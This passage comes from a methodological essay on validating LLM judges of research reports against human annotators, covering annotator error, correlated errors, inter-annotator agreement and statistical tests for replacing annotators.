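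A project with one annotator would have published only one of these rows. It would have reported that GPT-5.2 agrees with a human either 82% or 94% of the time, depending on the annotator, and readers would not have known that the other figure was possible. The difference matters for the study's main result, that 3.7% to 18.7% of claims lacked support, depending on how strict the judge was. The higher figures came from GPT-5.2, so a reader who shares the first annotator's tolerance for borderline claims has reason to discount them.

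In Bae's study, one person's labels changed the verdict on a dataset of invented personas. Bae tested whether the link between sex and occupation was as strong among the personas as in official Korean statistics. The dataset would fail if its link was less than 0.7 times as strong. The ratio was 0.58 when a program classified the job titles, so the dataset failed. It narrowly passed with Bae's own labels, which gave 0.73, and with Bae's labels supplemented by the program's, which gave 0.71. Bae reports all three ratios and concludes that the link is weaker than in the official statistics whichever labels are used, but that whether the dataset passes depends on the labels. A second annotator who classified a few common job titles differently might have pushed the ratio back below 0.7.

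### The case for one accountable expert

Many people who build AI products would say that a second opinion is irrelevant. Husain, in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, advises companies to find the one person, or perhaps two, whose judgement is crucial to the product's success, such as a lawyer for a tool that analyses contracts. That person labels each output pass or fail and writes down why. They set the standard, keep it consistent and feel responsible for the result. Willison (2024) identifies consistency as Husain's reason for preferring one expert to many. Lovejoy (2026), in *How to Leverage Domain Expertise*, likewise recommends a principal expert with clear accountability and a say in product decisions.

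There is a good argument for this advice. Whether a report is sufficient depends on its purpose and on how much harm a mistake would do. If a hospital's research director has to decide which reports are safe to act on, the director's threshold is the relevant one, because the director answers for the consequences. There may be no other correct threshold for a panel to discover. A majority vote among five colleagues could combine several thresholds into a standard that none of them holds, which would leave the judge no stable target to match. On this view, it isn't necessary to assume that other qualified people would label the reports the same way, because those who would label them differently are answering a different question.

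This argument settles whose standard applies, but it does not show that the director applied it correctly. The director decides how much evidence is enough, but may still be wrong about what a cited textbook says, misread a table, get tired or become stricter over the months. The audit therefore still depends on most of the premises, including consistency and correctness, and a second reader can help by looking for labels that the director would want to change.

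Husain's deliberately simple examples show the problem. The expert is supposed to ask only whether the AI achieved the desired outcome. In one example, an assistant cancels a flight without asking for confirmation. The expert's written critique calls this a critical oversight, but the expert passes the response because the assistant did what the user wanted. In another, an assistant asks for an account number without first verifying the user's identity. The expert also calls this a critical oversight, but fails the response. The desired-outcome criterion doesn't explain why the two verdicts differ, though there may be a good reason. Because the expert's reasons are in writing, someone else can at least notice the difference and ask about it.

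Some labels can also be checked without relying on anyone's authority. The program and all three language models in Bae's study classified building security guards as service workers. Bae overruled them and moved the guards to elementary occupations, which affected 28,754 personas. The official classification had moved them there in its 2018 revision, so Bae was right by the current rules and all four automated classifications were wrong. Bae's label is credible because Bae cites a published code that any reader can look up. An annotator of research reports can do something similar by noting the passage that contradicts a claim.

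The argument for using one expert also depends on the annotator being the person whose standard matters. Husain warns developers against standing in for the expert, and says that company leaders who take on the role should regularly check their assumptions against user feedback. An author of the study was the annotator in the audits of ATOD, of Patel and colleagues' failure categories, and of Bae's job titles. An author may know the rubric better than anyone, but also has an interest in the outcome.

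A published benchmark has many users with different purposes, so one person's threshold can't settle what is sufficient for all of them. It therefore matters whether other qualified people would assign the same labels. Bae says the most direct way to strengthen the study is to have a blind second annotator label 100 to 200 of the 757 job titles.

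## How the annotator's own errors change the judge's measured accuracy

When an annotator mislabels a report, the judge's measured accuracy falls if the judge labeled the report correctly, because the audit records a disagreement, and rises if the judge made the same mistake, because the audit records an agreement. Walter and Irwig note that people in medicine are tempted to assume a senior clinician is always right, at least compared with students, and that this assumption biases the error rates estimated for everyone else.

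### How the annotator's accuracy limits the judge's

When two graders choose between only two labels and disagree, one of them must be right. It follows that

judge's accuracy = agreement + annotator's errors that the judge avoided − annotator's errors that the judge repeated

with each term as a percentage of all the reports. In the running example, agreement is 85%. Suppose the annotator was right about 90 of the 100 reports. If the judge avoided all ten of the annotator's errors, it was right about 95 reports. If it repeated all ten, it was right about 75. Without further assumptions, the judge's accuracy could be anywhere from 75% to 95%.

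The judge's accuracy can't be 100%, because a perfect judge would have disagreed with the annotator only on the ten reports the annotator got wrong, and there were 15 disagreements. In general, if d is the disagreement rate and e is the annotator's error rate, the judge's error rate is between |d − e| and d + e. With 15 disagreements, the judge's accuracy is between 80% and 90% if the annotator is 95% accurate, and between 70% and 100% if the annotator is 85% accurate. These ranges are for the 100 audited reports, and sampling error makes them wider for all 1,000.

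In *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, Obradović (2022) derived the narrowest possible limits of this kind for medical tests. In one of his examples, a new test agrees with the reference test on 90% of patients, and the reference has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The new test's own sensitivity and specificity could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. The new test might therefore be better than the reference, but a study that treats the reference as perfect could never show this.

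### If the errors are independent

Many corrections assume that the judge's and the annotator's errors are *conditionally independent*. This means that among reports that really are sufficient, the judge is equally likely to err whether or not the annotator did, and the same is true among reports that really are insufficient.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give a correction for an annotator whose error rates are known. Suppose the annotator passes 95% of truly sufficient reports and fails 90% of truly insufficient ones. Since the annotator passed 65% of the sample, the share of reports that are truly sufficient must be

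(0.65 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 64.7%

Now let x be the share of all reports that are sufficient and passed by the judge, and y the share that are insufficient and passed by the judge. The annotator passed 60 of the judge's 70 passes and failed the other 10, so

0.60 = 0.95x + 0.10y

0.10 = 0.05x + 0.90y

The solution is x = 0.624 and y = 0.076. The judge therefore passed about 62 of the 65 sufficient reports and failed about 28 of the 35 insufficient ones. Its sensitivity rises from 92% to 96%, its specificity from 71% to 78%, and its accuracy from 85% to 90%.

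The judge's accuracy goes up because the annotator made about seven errors, and the judge avoided about six of them but was marked wrong for doing so. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, mention an early case of the same problem, in which computer diagnosis looked worse than it was because researchers scored it against a physician's diagnosis, which they assumed was correct.

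If the errors are independent, the table also limits the annotator's error rates. The annotator passed 5 of the 30 reports that the judge failed. Some of those 30 may be truly sufficient, and a competent annotator passes sufficient reports more often than insufficient ones. The annotator's pass rate on insufficient reports therefore can't be higher than 5/30, so the annotator's specificity is at least 83%. By the same reasoning, the annotator's sensitivity is at least 60/70, or 86%. For every combination of rates within those limits, the judge's accuracy is between 85% and 100%, so under independence the measured 85% is a lower limit, leaving sampling error aside.

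The exact correction needs the annotator's error rates, which Choi and colleagues suggest measuring on adjudicated examples. If the annotator had correctly failed 18 of 20 reports known to be insufficient, the estimated specificity would be 90%, with a 95% interval from 70% to 97%. At 97%, the judge's corrected accuracy would be 88%. At 70%, the equations give the judge an impossible sensitivity of 111%, so that specificity is wrong, the errors are not independent, or the sample was unusual. Labelling more reports in the main audit does not reduce the uncertainty about the annotator's error rates. That uncertainty also affects an AI system's score when researchers use the judge's error rates to correct it.

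### If the judge and the annotator make the same mistakes

Suppose instead that 10 of the 60 reports that both graders passed are really insufficient, and that the annotator was right about everything else. Then 55 reports are sufficient and 45 are insufficient. The judge was right about 50 of the sufficient reports and 25 of the insufficient ones, so its accuracy is 75% and its specificity is 25/45, or 56%. If the judge passes 700 of the 1,000 reports, about 200 of those will be insufficient, twice as many as the audit suggests.

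The same number of annotator errors could also make the judge look less accurate than it is. If the ten reports that only the annotator failed are all sufficient, and the annotator made no other mistakes, then the judge's accuracy is 95% and it caught every insufficient report.

| Assumption about the annotator | Annotator's accuracy | Judge's accuracy | Judge's sensitivity | Judge's specificity |
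|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 85% | 92% | 71% |
| Independent errors, at the rates used above | 93% | 90% | 96% | 78% |
| Wrongly failed 10 reports that the judge passed | 90% | 95% | 93% | 100% |
| Wrongly passed 10 reports that the judge also passed | 90% | 75% | 91% | 56% |

All four rows produce the same counts of 60, 10, 5 and 25, so no statistic calculated from them can distinguish between the rows. A larger audit by the same annotator would only estimate the same four proportions more precisely. Choi and colleagues reach the same conclusion for cases when each item has a single label from a person of unknown reliability.

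Rereading only the cases where the judge and the annotator disagree does not establish the judge's accuracy. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) describes rechecking 46 cases where two OpenAI models had disagreed with the annotators. The annotators were wrong in many of them, and correcting those errors would raise the accuracy of one of the models, GPT-4o, to 91%. The researchers called that conclusion premature because they had not checked whether the annotators and the models had agreed on wrong labels in other cases.

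Obradović shows that a modest assumption about shared errors narrows the range of the judge's possible accuracy. He says a test has a "tendency to wrongly agree" if it is more likely than not to repeat a mistake the reference makes. If the judge has this tendency, it repeats at least as many of the annotator's errors as it avoids, so its accuracy is at most 85%. With an annotator who is 90% accurate, the range shrinks from 75–95% to 75–85%. Whether the judge is better or worse than its measured accuracy therefore depends largely on whether it tends to repeat the annotator's mistakes.

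### Why both might miss the same fault

Obradović's main application is a rapid COVID-19 test, which the manufacturer compared with a laboratory test. Both used swabs, usually from the same part of the nose or throat. If there was no virus at that spot, both tests were likely to miss the infection. The rapid test missed 15.4% of the infections that the laboratory test found. Assuming that the laboratory test caught 90% of infections and gave no false alarms, Obradović estimated that the rapid test missed 20% to 24% of all infections.

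If a report describes work that nobody did, as some of the papers in *Into the Unknown* did, a judge and an annotator who see only the report have similar difficulty detecting this. Language models are good at writing fluently, and fluent writing makes even a fault visible in the text easy to miss, because a reader has little reason to stop and recalculate a number.

There is good evidence that human reviewers miss many errors. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes an experiment in which investigators put nine significant errors into clinical trial manuscripts. Peer reviewers found three on average, and nearly a quarter found one or none. *The role of large language models in the peer-review process* describes a test in which GPT-4, an older model, found 7 of 13 planted errors, about as many as human reviewers. If a reviewer missed two-thirds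 of errors and a model missed 6 in 13, they would miss the same error about 31% of the time even if their misses were unrelated. These rates are for individual errors. The rates for passing a whole insufficient report could be much lower, because a reviewer who finds only three of nine serious errors may still reject the paper.

Other studies suggest that the misses are related. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark in which models answer riddles, two people disagreed about whether an answer was correct in 27% of the cases where two judges disagreed, 8.4 times the rate where the judges agreed. Answers that are hard for judges to grade are therefore often hard for people too, and this shared difficulty is enough to break the independence assumption. If both graders are nearly always right about easy reports and often wrong about hard ones, they will make errors on the same reports more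 often than they would by chance.

*Tampered ML* (2026) is closer to research grading. Each item pairs a machine learning experiment with a version containing a planted flaw. In a non-random sample, people with graduate-level training upheld 38 of the 41 items (93%) that three leading models had all answered correctly, but only 52 of the 79 (66%) that all three had failed. Some of the rejected items probably had no real flaw, so the models were unfairly marked wrong on them. Others may have had a real flaw that people also found hard to see. These two explanations have opposite implications for the models' accuracy.

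There is also evidence against shared errors. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), a Qwen judge was poor at distinguishing good analysis from plausible but wrong statements. It rated human-written literature reviews 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490, while experts ranked the human reviews first. Fluency seems to have raised the judge's ratings, but it did not mislead the experts, so an audit against their labels would have exposed the problem as disagreement. An annotator who knows the literature well is probably less likely to repeat a judge's mistakes than one who has only the report. But none of these studies counted how often a person and a judge passed the same flawed report, so the size of the effect in a given audit is unknown.

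### Estimating error rates when nobody knows the truth

*Latent-class models* treat the correct label as unknown and estimate it together with each rater's error rates. Dawid and Skene developed a widely used version for medical records in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). The procedure starts with a guess at each item's label, such as the majority vote. It uses these guesses to estimate how often each rater errs, then recalculates the probability of each label, giving more weight to raters who seem more reliable. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

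The verdicts of one judge and one annotator aren't enough to estimate the share of sufficient reports and each grader's sensitivity and specificity. Those are five unknowns, and the table of verdicts has four cells that add up to 100%, so it contains only three independent numbers. With a third rater, there are eight possible combinations of verdicts, which give seven independent numbers for seven unknowns.

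Hui and Walter showed that two raters can be enough if they rate two populations. If the share of positive cases differs between the populations but each rater's error rates stay the same, the data provide six independent numbers for estimating six unknowns. They applied this to two tuberculosis tests, Mantoux and Tine, in a school district and a sanatorium. The model estimated that 2.7% of people in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium were infected, and that Mantoux missed 3.4% of infections and Tine 3.1%. The tests had missed similar shares, 3.0% and 3.3%, among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture.

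An auditor could apply the same method to reports from a strong AI system and a weak one. But the judge's error rates would have to be the same for both, and the PaperBench results described earlier suggest that a judge makes far fewer false passes on very poor work. The graders must also do better than chance, because reversing all the labels in any solution gives another solution.

The models described so far also assume conditional independence. Hui and Walter considered this reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example fits that description less clearly, since Mantoux and Tine both rely on the same immune reaction. The culture results suggest that this had little effect on their estimates of missed infections, but an audit of research reports rarely has a comparable check. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption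 in diagnostic latent class models* explains that the assumption often fails because tests work in similar ways or because they all do better on severe cases.

### Why more language models are not enough

It would be convenient to get the extra raters from other language models, which cost much less than people. A simple example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that half of the reports are sufficient and that each grader is equally accurate on both kinds. If errors are independent, two graders with accuracies p and q agree at a rate A given by

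2A − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Suppose two judges agree with each other on 95% of reports, and each agrees with the annotator on 80%. The latent-class model's only solution in which all three do better than chance gives each judge an accuracy of 97% and the annotator 82%. But the same agreement rates would arise if the annotator were always right, each judge were only 80% accurate, and the judges shared most of their errors. If those errors are spread evenly over both kinds of report, the model fits the data perfectly but gets the accuracies badly wrong.

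Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, found this kind of failure when they asked the same model repeatedly. Seven open-weight models each judged up to 250 answers ten times, under three prompts. On the balanced part of the benchmark, ten verdicts from one model contained about as much information as one or two independent ones. A latent-class model that assumed the verdicts were independent counted the repetition as evidence of accuracy. In all 42 settings, it underestimated the sum of the judge's false-pass and false-fail rates, by a median of 31 percentage points. Its 95% intervals for the false-pass rate never included the value calculated from human labels.

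Adding a parameter for the correlation considerably improved the intervals for the false-pass rate, which then included the human-label value in about 90% of settings on the balanced part. However, most of the bias remained in simulations with a correlation of 0.9.

Using different models as judges makes their errors less correlated, but not independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges that chose the better of two chatbot answers. Ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21. By the design-effect formula, they were equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each more than 90% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to about 1.4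 independent judges. The correlation was much lower, 0.07, between the errors of a leading model and those of a small one.

Part of the 0.56 correlation may come from mistakes in the reference labels. When a label is wrong, all the judges that give the right answer are marked wrong on the same pair. If 3% of the labels were wrong and the judges made independent errors on 5% of pairs, each judge would appear to err on about 8%, and their errors would have an apparent correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues tested this effect by reversing up to 10% of labels at random, and the correlation hardly changed. But they used the small models, which already made so many errors that a few more would not matter much.

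Mistaken labels are a less likely explanation when models choose the same wrong answer from several options. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choices, and more accurate models shared more errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

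A different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of two cheaper "decision models" from different vendors were correlated with those of general language models. Possible causes included overly literal reading, shared training and disagreement among the human raters, but the data were not sufficient to distinguish between them.

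Newer statistical methods try to model the errors that raters share. *JABER* (2026), for example, jointly estimates whether a label is correct and whether the raters have a common bias. Such a method still requires either an assumption about the form of the bias or some labels from a source that doesn't share it. For a research report, the nearest equivalent to Hui and Walter's blood test is a check that doesn't depend on reading the report, such as rerunning the code or looking up the cited passage.

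## What a second and third annotator add

Suppose a second annotator labels the same 100 reports with the same rubric, without seeing the first annotator's labels or the judge's verdicts. The table below splits the running example's four counts by the second annotator's labels.

| Judge | First annotator | Second annotator: sufficient | Second annotator: insufficient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
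| Sufficient | Sufficient | 56 | 4 | 60 |
| Sufficient | Insufficient | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Insufficient | Sufficient | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Insufficient | Insufficient | 2 | 23 | 25 |

The two annotators agree on 88 reports, with a kappa of 0.74. The judge agrees with each of them on 85.

The judge and the first annotator disagreed on 15 reports. The second annotator sided with the first on nine of these and with the judge on six, so some of the 15 disagreements may well be the first annotator's mistakes. The second annotator also disagreed with six of the 85 verdicts that the judge and the first annotator shared, which there had been no reason to question before.

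The evidence that the judge is lenient is now stronger too. The judge passed six of the 29 reports that both annotators failed, and failed only three of the 59 that both annotators passed.

### What agreement between annotators measures

An agreement study tests whether a rubric leads different people to the same label. If the rubric doesn't, the judge's score depends on who supplied the reference labels.

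If every report has one correct label, one of the two annotators is wrong on each of the 12 reports where they disagree, so their average error rate is at least 6%. Both may also be wrong about any of the other 88 reports, even though they agree on them.

Annotators who learned the task from the same guide can easily make the same mistake. If the guide contains an error about statistics, two careful annotators will both apply it and agree. They will probably also agree if neither has the material that would reveal a fault, such as the execution logs in *Into the Unknown*.

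Adding a third annotator from the same group doesn't solve this problem, but it can show which annotator disagrees with the other two. If kappa is 0.5 between the first annotator and each of the others, and 0.8 between those two, the first annotator is reading the rubric differently, but may still be right.

### How to run an agreement study

The second annotator can read a random 40 of the 100 reports, which would take 400 hours instead of 1,000. The subset has to be random because agreement on reports that someone picked for being difficult, or for being quick to read, is a poor guide to agreement on the rest.

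If the first annotator spent the same 400 hours labelling 40 new reports, the interval for agreement with the judge would narrow from 77–91% to 78–90%, assuming that agreement stayed at 85%. Having someone else label 40 of the reports the first annotator has already labelled seems a much better use of the time, because a single-annotator audit gives no information about whether a second person would agree with the first.

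The annotators need to work independently. They can practise on some reports together and improve the rubric, but those reports shouldn't count towards the final agreement figure, because people who have discussed a report will agree about it more than they would about a new one. For the same reason, the rubric should stay fixed once the real labelling starts.

The choice of second annotator also matters. A student trained by the first annotator may reproduce that annotator's habits, and their agreement would then show how well the training worked. If the audit's readers will include people from other institutions, agreement with a qualified person from one of those institutions would be a better test.

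If the rubric has several criteria, each one needs its own agreement figure. Two people might agree on 97% of reports when judging whether the citations exist, but on only 70% when judging whether the analysis is deep enough. Reporting only the average of 84% would hide the fact that the judge's scores for depth rest on much less reliable labels.

Finally, each agreement figure needs a confidence interval. If the annotators agreed on 35 of the 40 reports (88%), the 95% interval would run from 74% to 95%. If they agreed on 88 of 100, it would run from 80% to 93%. So 40 shared reports are enough to discover that a rubric doesn't work, but not to distinguish good agreement from excellent.

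### Comparing the judge with a second person

Agreement between people provides a baseline for a judge's score. A kappa of 0.52 looks mediocre if two experts reach 0.85 with each other, but quite good if they reach only 0.54.

The second situation came up in a study of how chatbots respond when users challenge their answers. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, collected 32,340 responses from 14 models. A judge based on Llama 3.3 70B classified each response in four ways, including whether the model had maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its original claim. One expert labelled 320 of the responses. A second expert then labelled 100 of those 320 without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. The table gives the kappas:

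| What the graders classified | Judge and first expert (320 responses) | Two experts (100 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| What happened to the original claim | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Whose authority the response relied on | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| How the response handled the disagreement socially | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| What support it offered | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The judge's kappa on the fate of the original claim is almost the same as the experts'. Alnasser and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the difficulty lies in the distinctions themselves and not in the judge. This interpretation has some support, since both kappas rose to 0.67 when they merged "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced".

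Another result, however, suggests that the distinctions were not the main problem. If they were, the judge should have done well on the 69 of 100 responses that were clear enough for both experts to give the same label, but it matched that label on only 31 of them (44.9%). It matched the experts' shared labels 84% to 96% of the time on the other three classifications, and 85% of the time on this one after the merging. So the judge seems to have had trouble with the finer distinctions even where the experts did not.

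The published figures are also hard to reconcile. Even if the judge had sided with the first expert on all 31 responses that the experts disagreed on, it would have matched that expert on only 62 of the 100, but it matched the same expert on 70.9% of the full 320. Either the judge did much worse on this subset than on the other 220 responses, or one of the figures is wrong.

The similar kappas are not strong evidence on their own that the judge performs as well as a second expert. By the usual approximation, the 95% intervals are about 0.41 to 0.67 for the experts' kappa of 0.54 and about 0.44 to 0.60 for the judge's 0.52, so the judge could be noticeably better or worse.

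On the other three classifications, the judge agreed with the first expert more than the second expert did. MSI-Bench has a similar result, with agreement of 0.63 for its judge and 0.56 between annotators. This does not necessarily mean that anything is wrong, because random slips by two people lower their agreement with each other. Slips in two rounds of labelling likewise lower one person's agreement with their own earlier labels, so neither figure is an upper limit for a judge.

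A less flattering possibility is that the second expert was less accurate than the first, or that the judge and the first expert shared a reading of the codebook that the second expert didn't. Comparing the judge with the second expert on the same 100 responses would help distinguish these explanations. On the question of whose authority a response relied on, a kappa near 0.78 with both experts would suggest that the judge is close to a standard that each expert applies imperfectly. Kappas of 0.78 with the first expert and 0.56 with the second would make the judge look more like a copy of the first.

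### When the other annotators are weak

How impressive it is for a judge to be "as good as another annotator" depends on how accurate the annotators are. Suppose a judge labels 80% of reports correctly. The table compares it with two groups of people, assuming that everyone's errors are independent and equally common on sufficient and insufficient reports.

| Who the annotators are | Accuracy of each annotator | Agreement between two annotators | Agreement between the judge and one annotator |
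|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained readers | 70% | 58% | 62% |
| Experts | 95% | 90.5% | 77% |

The judge agrees with the untrained readers more than they agree with each other, so a study that recruited them could report that the judge is better than a typical human annotator. A study that recruited experts would find the same judge 13.5 percentage points worse than a typical annotator.

A careful reader would notice the problem in the first row, because 58% is barely better than chance. This check fails if the untrained readers make the same mistakes. If they all pass any report with a long list of references, they will agree closely with each other and with a judge that has the same habit. Including a few reports with known faults would let the researchers see directly whether the annotators catch those faults.

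### The alternative annotator test

Even with good annotators, someone has to decide how close to them the judge must be. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a formal procedure for this. It asks whether the judge represents a group of annotators about as well as one of its own members does. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the procedure has five steps:

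1. Leave out one annotator. For each report, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the judge and the share who agree with the annotator left out.
2. Count how often the judge's share is at least as high as the annotator's, and how often the annotator's is at least as high as the judge's. A tie counts for both.
3. Subtract the judge's rate from the annotator's. The judge wins against this annotator if a one-sided t-test shows that the difference is smaller than a margin, ε, which allows for the judge being cheaper and faster than a person.
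4. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct for having run several tests.
5. Calculate the *winning rate*, the share of annotators the judge wins against. If it is at least 0.5, the judge passes the test.

The procedure needs at least three annotators to work properly. With two, leaving one out means comparing the judge with the only person left, so the result depends on that person's quirks. Calderon and colleagues recommend labelling 50 to 100 items. They suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled workers such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers.

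To apply the test to the running example, suppose a third annotator labels the same 100 reports and agrees with each of the other two on 88 and with the judge on 85. We begin by leaving out the first annotator. On the 85 reports where the judge and the first annotator agree, they tie automatically. On the other 15, suppose the two remaining annotators both side with the first annotator on seven, both side with the judge on four, and split on four, which are also ties.

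The judge therefore does at least as well as the first annotator on 85 + 4 + 4 = 93 reports, and the first annotator does at least as well as the judge on 85 + 4 + 7 = 96. The difference, d, is 0.03. The test statistic is

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the report-by-report differences, here 0.33, and n is 100. With a margin of 0.1, t is −2.1 and the p-value is about 0.02. If the other two annotators give the same counts, all three results remain significant after the correction, and the judge passes with a winning rate of 1. With a margin of 0.05, t is only −0.6 and the judge fails.

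The choice of margin matters just as much in real data. Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets, including restaurant reviews, images of skin lesions and summaries of news articles. The models failed on almost every dataset with margins below 0.05 and passed on almost every one with margins above 0.3. At the recommended margins, at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets with at least one form of prompt.

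They say that researchers can choose any margin they can justify, but they recommend a larger one for experts because replacing an expert saves more money than replacing a crowd worker. This gives the judge the most leeway where people most need expert labels. Someone deciding which medical reports to act on would probably want a smaller margin for experts, even though experts are expensive.

A margin of 0.2 is especially generous for yes-or-no verdicts. If the judge and an annotator disagree on 15% of reports, d can't exceed 0.15, because every other report is a tie. With 400 reports, such a judge would pass at 0.2 even if the remaining annotators rejected its verdict in every disagreement.

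Ties also help a judge when one label dominates. Suppose all three annotators pass the same 95 of 100 reports and fail the other five. A judge that passes every report ties on the 95 and loses on the five, so d is 0.05. It therefore passes the test at a margin of 0.1, even though it recognises none of the insufficient reports.

Calderon and colleagues found a similar case in the news summaries, where experts had given the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. The only model that passed the test on this criterion was a small one from Mistral, which also gave the top score most of the time. Across all four criteria, its scores had a correlation of just 0.12 with the experts'. They correct for this by weighting each item by how rare its majority label is, as in the inverse-probability weighting described earlier. With these weights, the sufficient and insufficient reports count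 equally overall, d rises to 0.5, and the judge that marks every report sufficient fails the test.

They also compare judges by the average of the rates from step 2, which they call the *average advantage probability*. In the running example it is 93%, but 89 of those 93 reports are ties, and the judge did better than the first annotator on only four.

Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could misuse the test by recruiting weak annotators. In their simulations, a judge that was much more accurate than the annotators could pass with no margin. They ask researchers to publish the agreement between annotators, describe who the annotators were, and, if that agreement is low, use a margin below 0.1 with more items.

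### A test for projects with one expert

Many projects have only one trusted expert annotator. Calderon and colleagues offer a variant of their test for this case. The expert's labels serve as the reference, and several non-experts label the same items. The test checks whether the judge matches the expert about as well as a non-expert does.

With pass-or-fail verdicts, d is the non-expert's agreement with the expert minus the judge's. The judge in the running example matched its annotator on 85 reports. It would clearly be the better substitute if two graduate students each matched the same annotator on 70, and clearly the worse one if they each matched on 95.

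This comparison is useful when a project has run out of expert time. If the expert has labelled 100 of 1,000 reports, for example, the project must decide whether the judge or students should label the other 900. The comparison requires the students to label the first 100 too, so a single-annotator audit can't use it as it stands.

The variant treats the expert's labels as correct, so a judge gets credit for repeating the expert's mistakes, as it does in a single-annotator audit. The result also depends heavily on the choice of non-experts, and Calderon and colleagues say their procedure can't fully prevent someone from choosing poor ones.

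### Swapping the judge into a panel

The alternative annotator test works best when the same people label every item, but this is often impractical for research reports. Few people could competently label reports on both contract law and protein folding, so a project might need different annotators for each subject.

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) presents a version of the test that doesn't need shared annotators. Each item needs at least three human labels, but it doesn't matter who gave them. The test draws a random sample of items, with replacement, and three human labels for each. It then makes a copy of the sample in which the judge's label replaces one of the three on each item. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha, the chance-corrected measure of agreement, for both the original and the copy. It repeats this several hundred times, and the judge passes if the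 replacement lowers agreement by no more than the permitted amount in more than 95% of the repetitions.

The permitted loss depends on how much people disagree. For panels of three it is

margin = 0.1 × (1 − agreement among people)

If people have an alpha of 0.60, the mixed panels can fall to 0.56, but if people have 0.90, the mixed panels can fall only to 0.89. In both cases, if the judge uses each label about as often as people do, it can disagree with a person about 15% more often than two people disagree with each other.

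The judge in the running example fails this test. The annotators disagree with each other on 12% of reports, so the judge can disagree with them on at most about 14% and still pass, but it disagrees on 15%. Alpha is 0.74 for the human panel and 0.69 for the mixed panel, a loss of about 0.05, which exceeds the margin of 0.03. The same judge passed the alternative annotator test at all three recommended margins. The results differ because the tests allow different amounts of loss, and the new one is strict when people rarely disagree.

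The two tests often give different results on real data too. Omar and colleagues applied both to 94 combinations of a judge and a dataset, using a margin of 0.1 for the older test. The results matched in 68 combinations (72%). The new test passed 44 combinations and the older one 42, so about 50% would have matched by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.44. On the news summaries, the older test passed six of 11 judges and the new one only two. A statement that a judge "can replace a human annotator" therefore needs to include the name of the test and the margin.

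Some evidence suggests that the new test makes better decisions than the older one. In simulations where the researchers knew the true labels, it passed more of the judges that were better than the annotators, while wrongly passing worse ones at the same rate. The researchers could also check it on one real dataset with established labels, a set of photographs that people labelled correctly 94% of the time. It passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. However, labelling photographs is very different from deciding whether a research report is sufficient.

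### How often judges pass

Omar and colleagues ran the test with 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could handle every format, which left 201 judge-dataset pairs. With the default prompt, which asked the model to reason before answering, judges passed in 71 pairs (35%). With each judge's best prompt, they passed in 95 (47%).

The second figure probably somewhat overestimates how often a judge deserves to pass. A judge counted as passing if any of its four or five prompts passed, and the researchers used the same items to choose the prompt and to run the test. A project that tries several prompts should run the final test on new labels.

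In 49 of the 71 passes, the mixed panel agreed more than the human panel did. Omar and colleagues suggest that using such a judge may be better than recruiting another annotator from the same group. That would be true if the judge is closer to the correct answer than a typical annotator. The judge could also be closer to a mistake that most of the annotators make, and the test cannot detect such shared errors.

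The task mattered more than the choice of model. Every judge passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, and none passed on how persuasive an argument was or how lonely the writer of a text sounded. People agreed very closely about loneliness (0.90) but not much about persuasiveness (0.31), so human agreement alone doesn't predict whether a judge will pass. None of the 20 datasets contains research reports. The news summaries are probably the closest, and only two of Google's Gemini models passed on those.

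Omar and colleagues recommend about 100 items, but yes-or-no verdicts need more items than that. In their simulations with four possible labels, judges that were better than the annotators passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. With two labels, as in a yes-or-no verdict, they passed 82% of the time with 200 items. In the running example, three labels for each of 200 reports would take 6,000 hours of reading, so a project with long reports is much more likely to run these tests on individual claims or rubric items.

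The new test is weak when people barely agree, because it then permits a large loss of agreement and there is little to lose. In the simulations, a judge that assigned labels at random passed 62% to 92% of the time when the human alpha was below 0.05, but never when it was above 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2. Some of their own datasets are below that, including several in which people chose the better of two AI-generated images or recordings.

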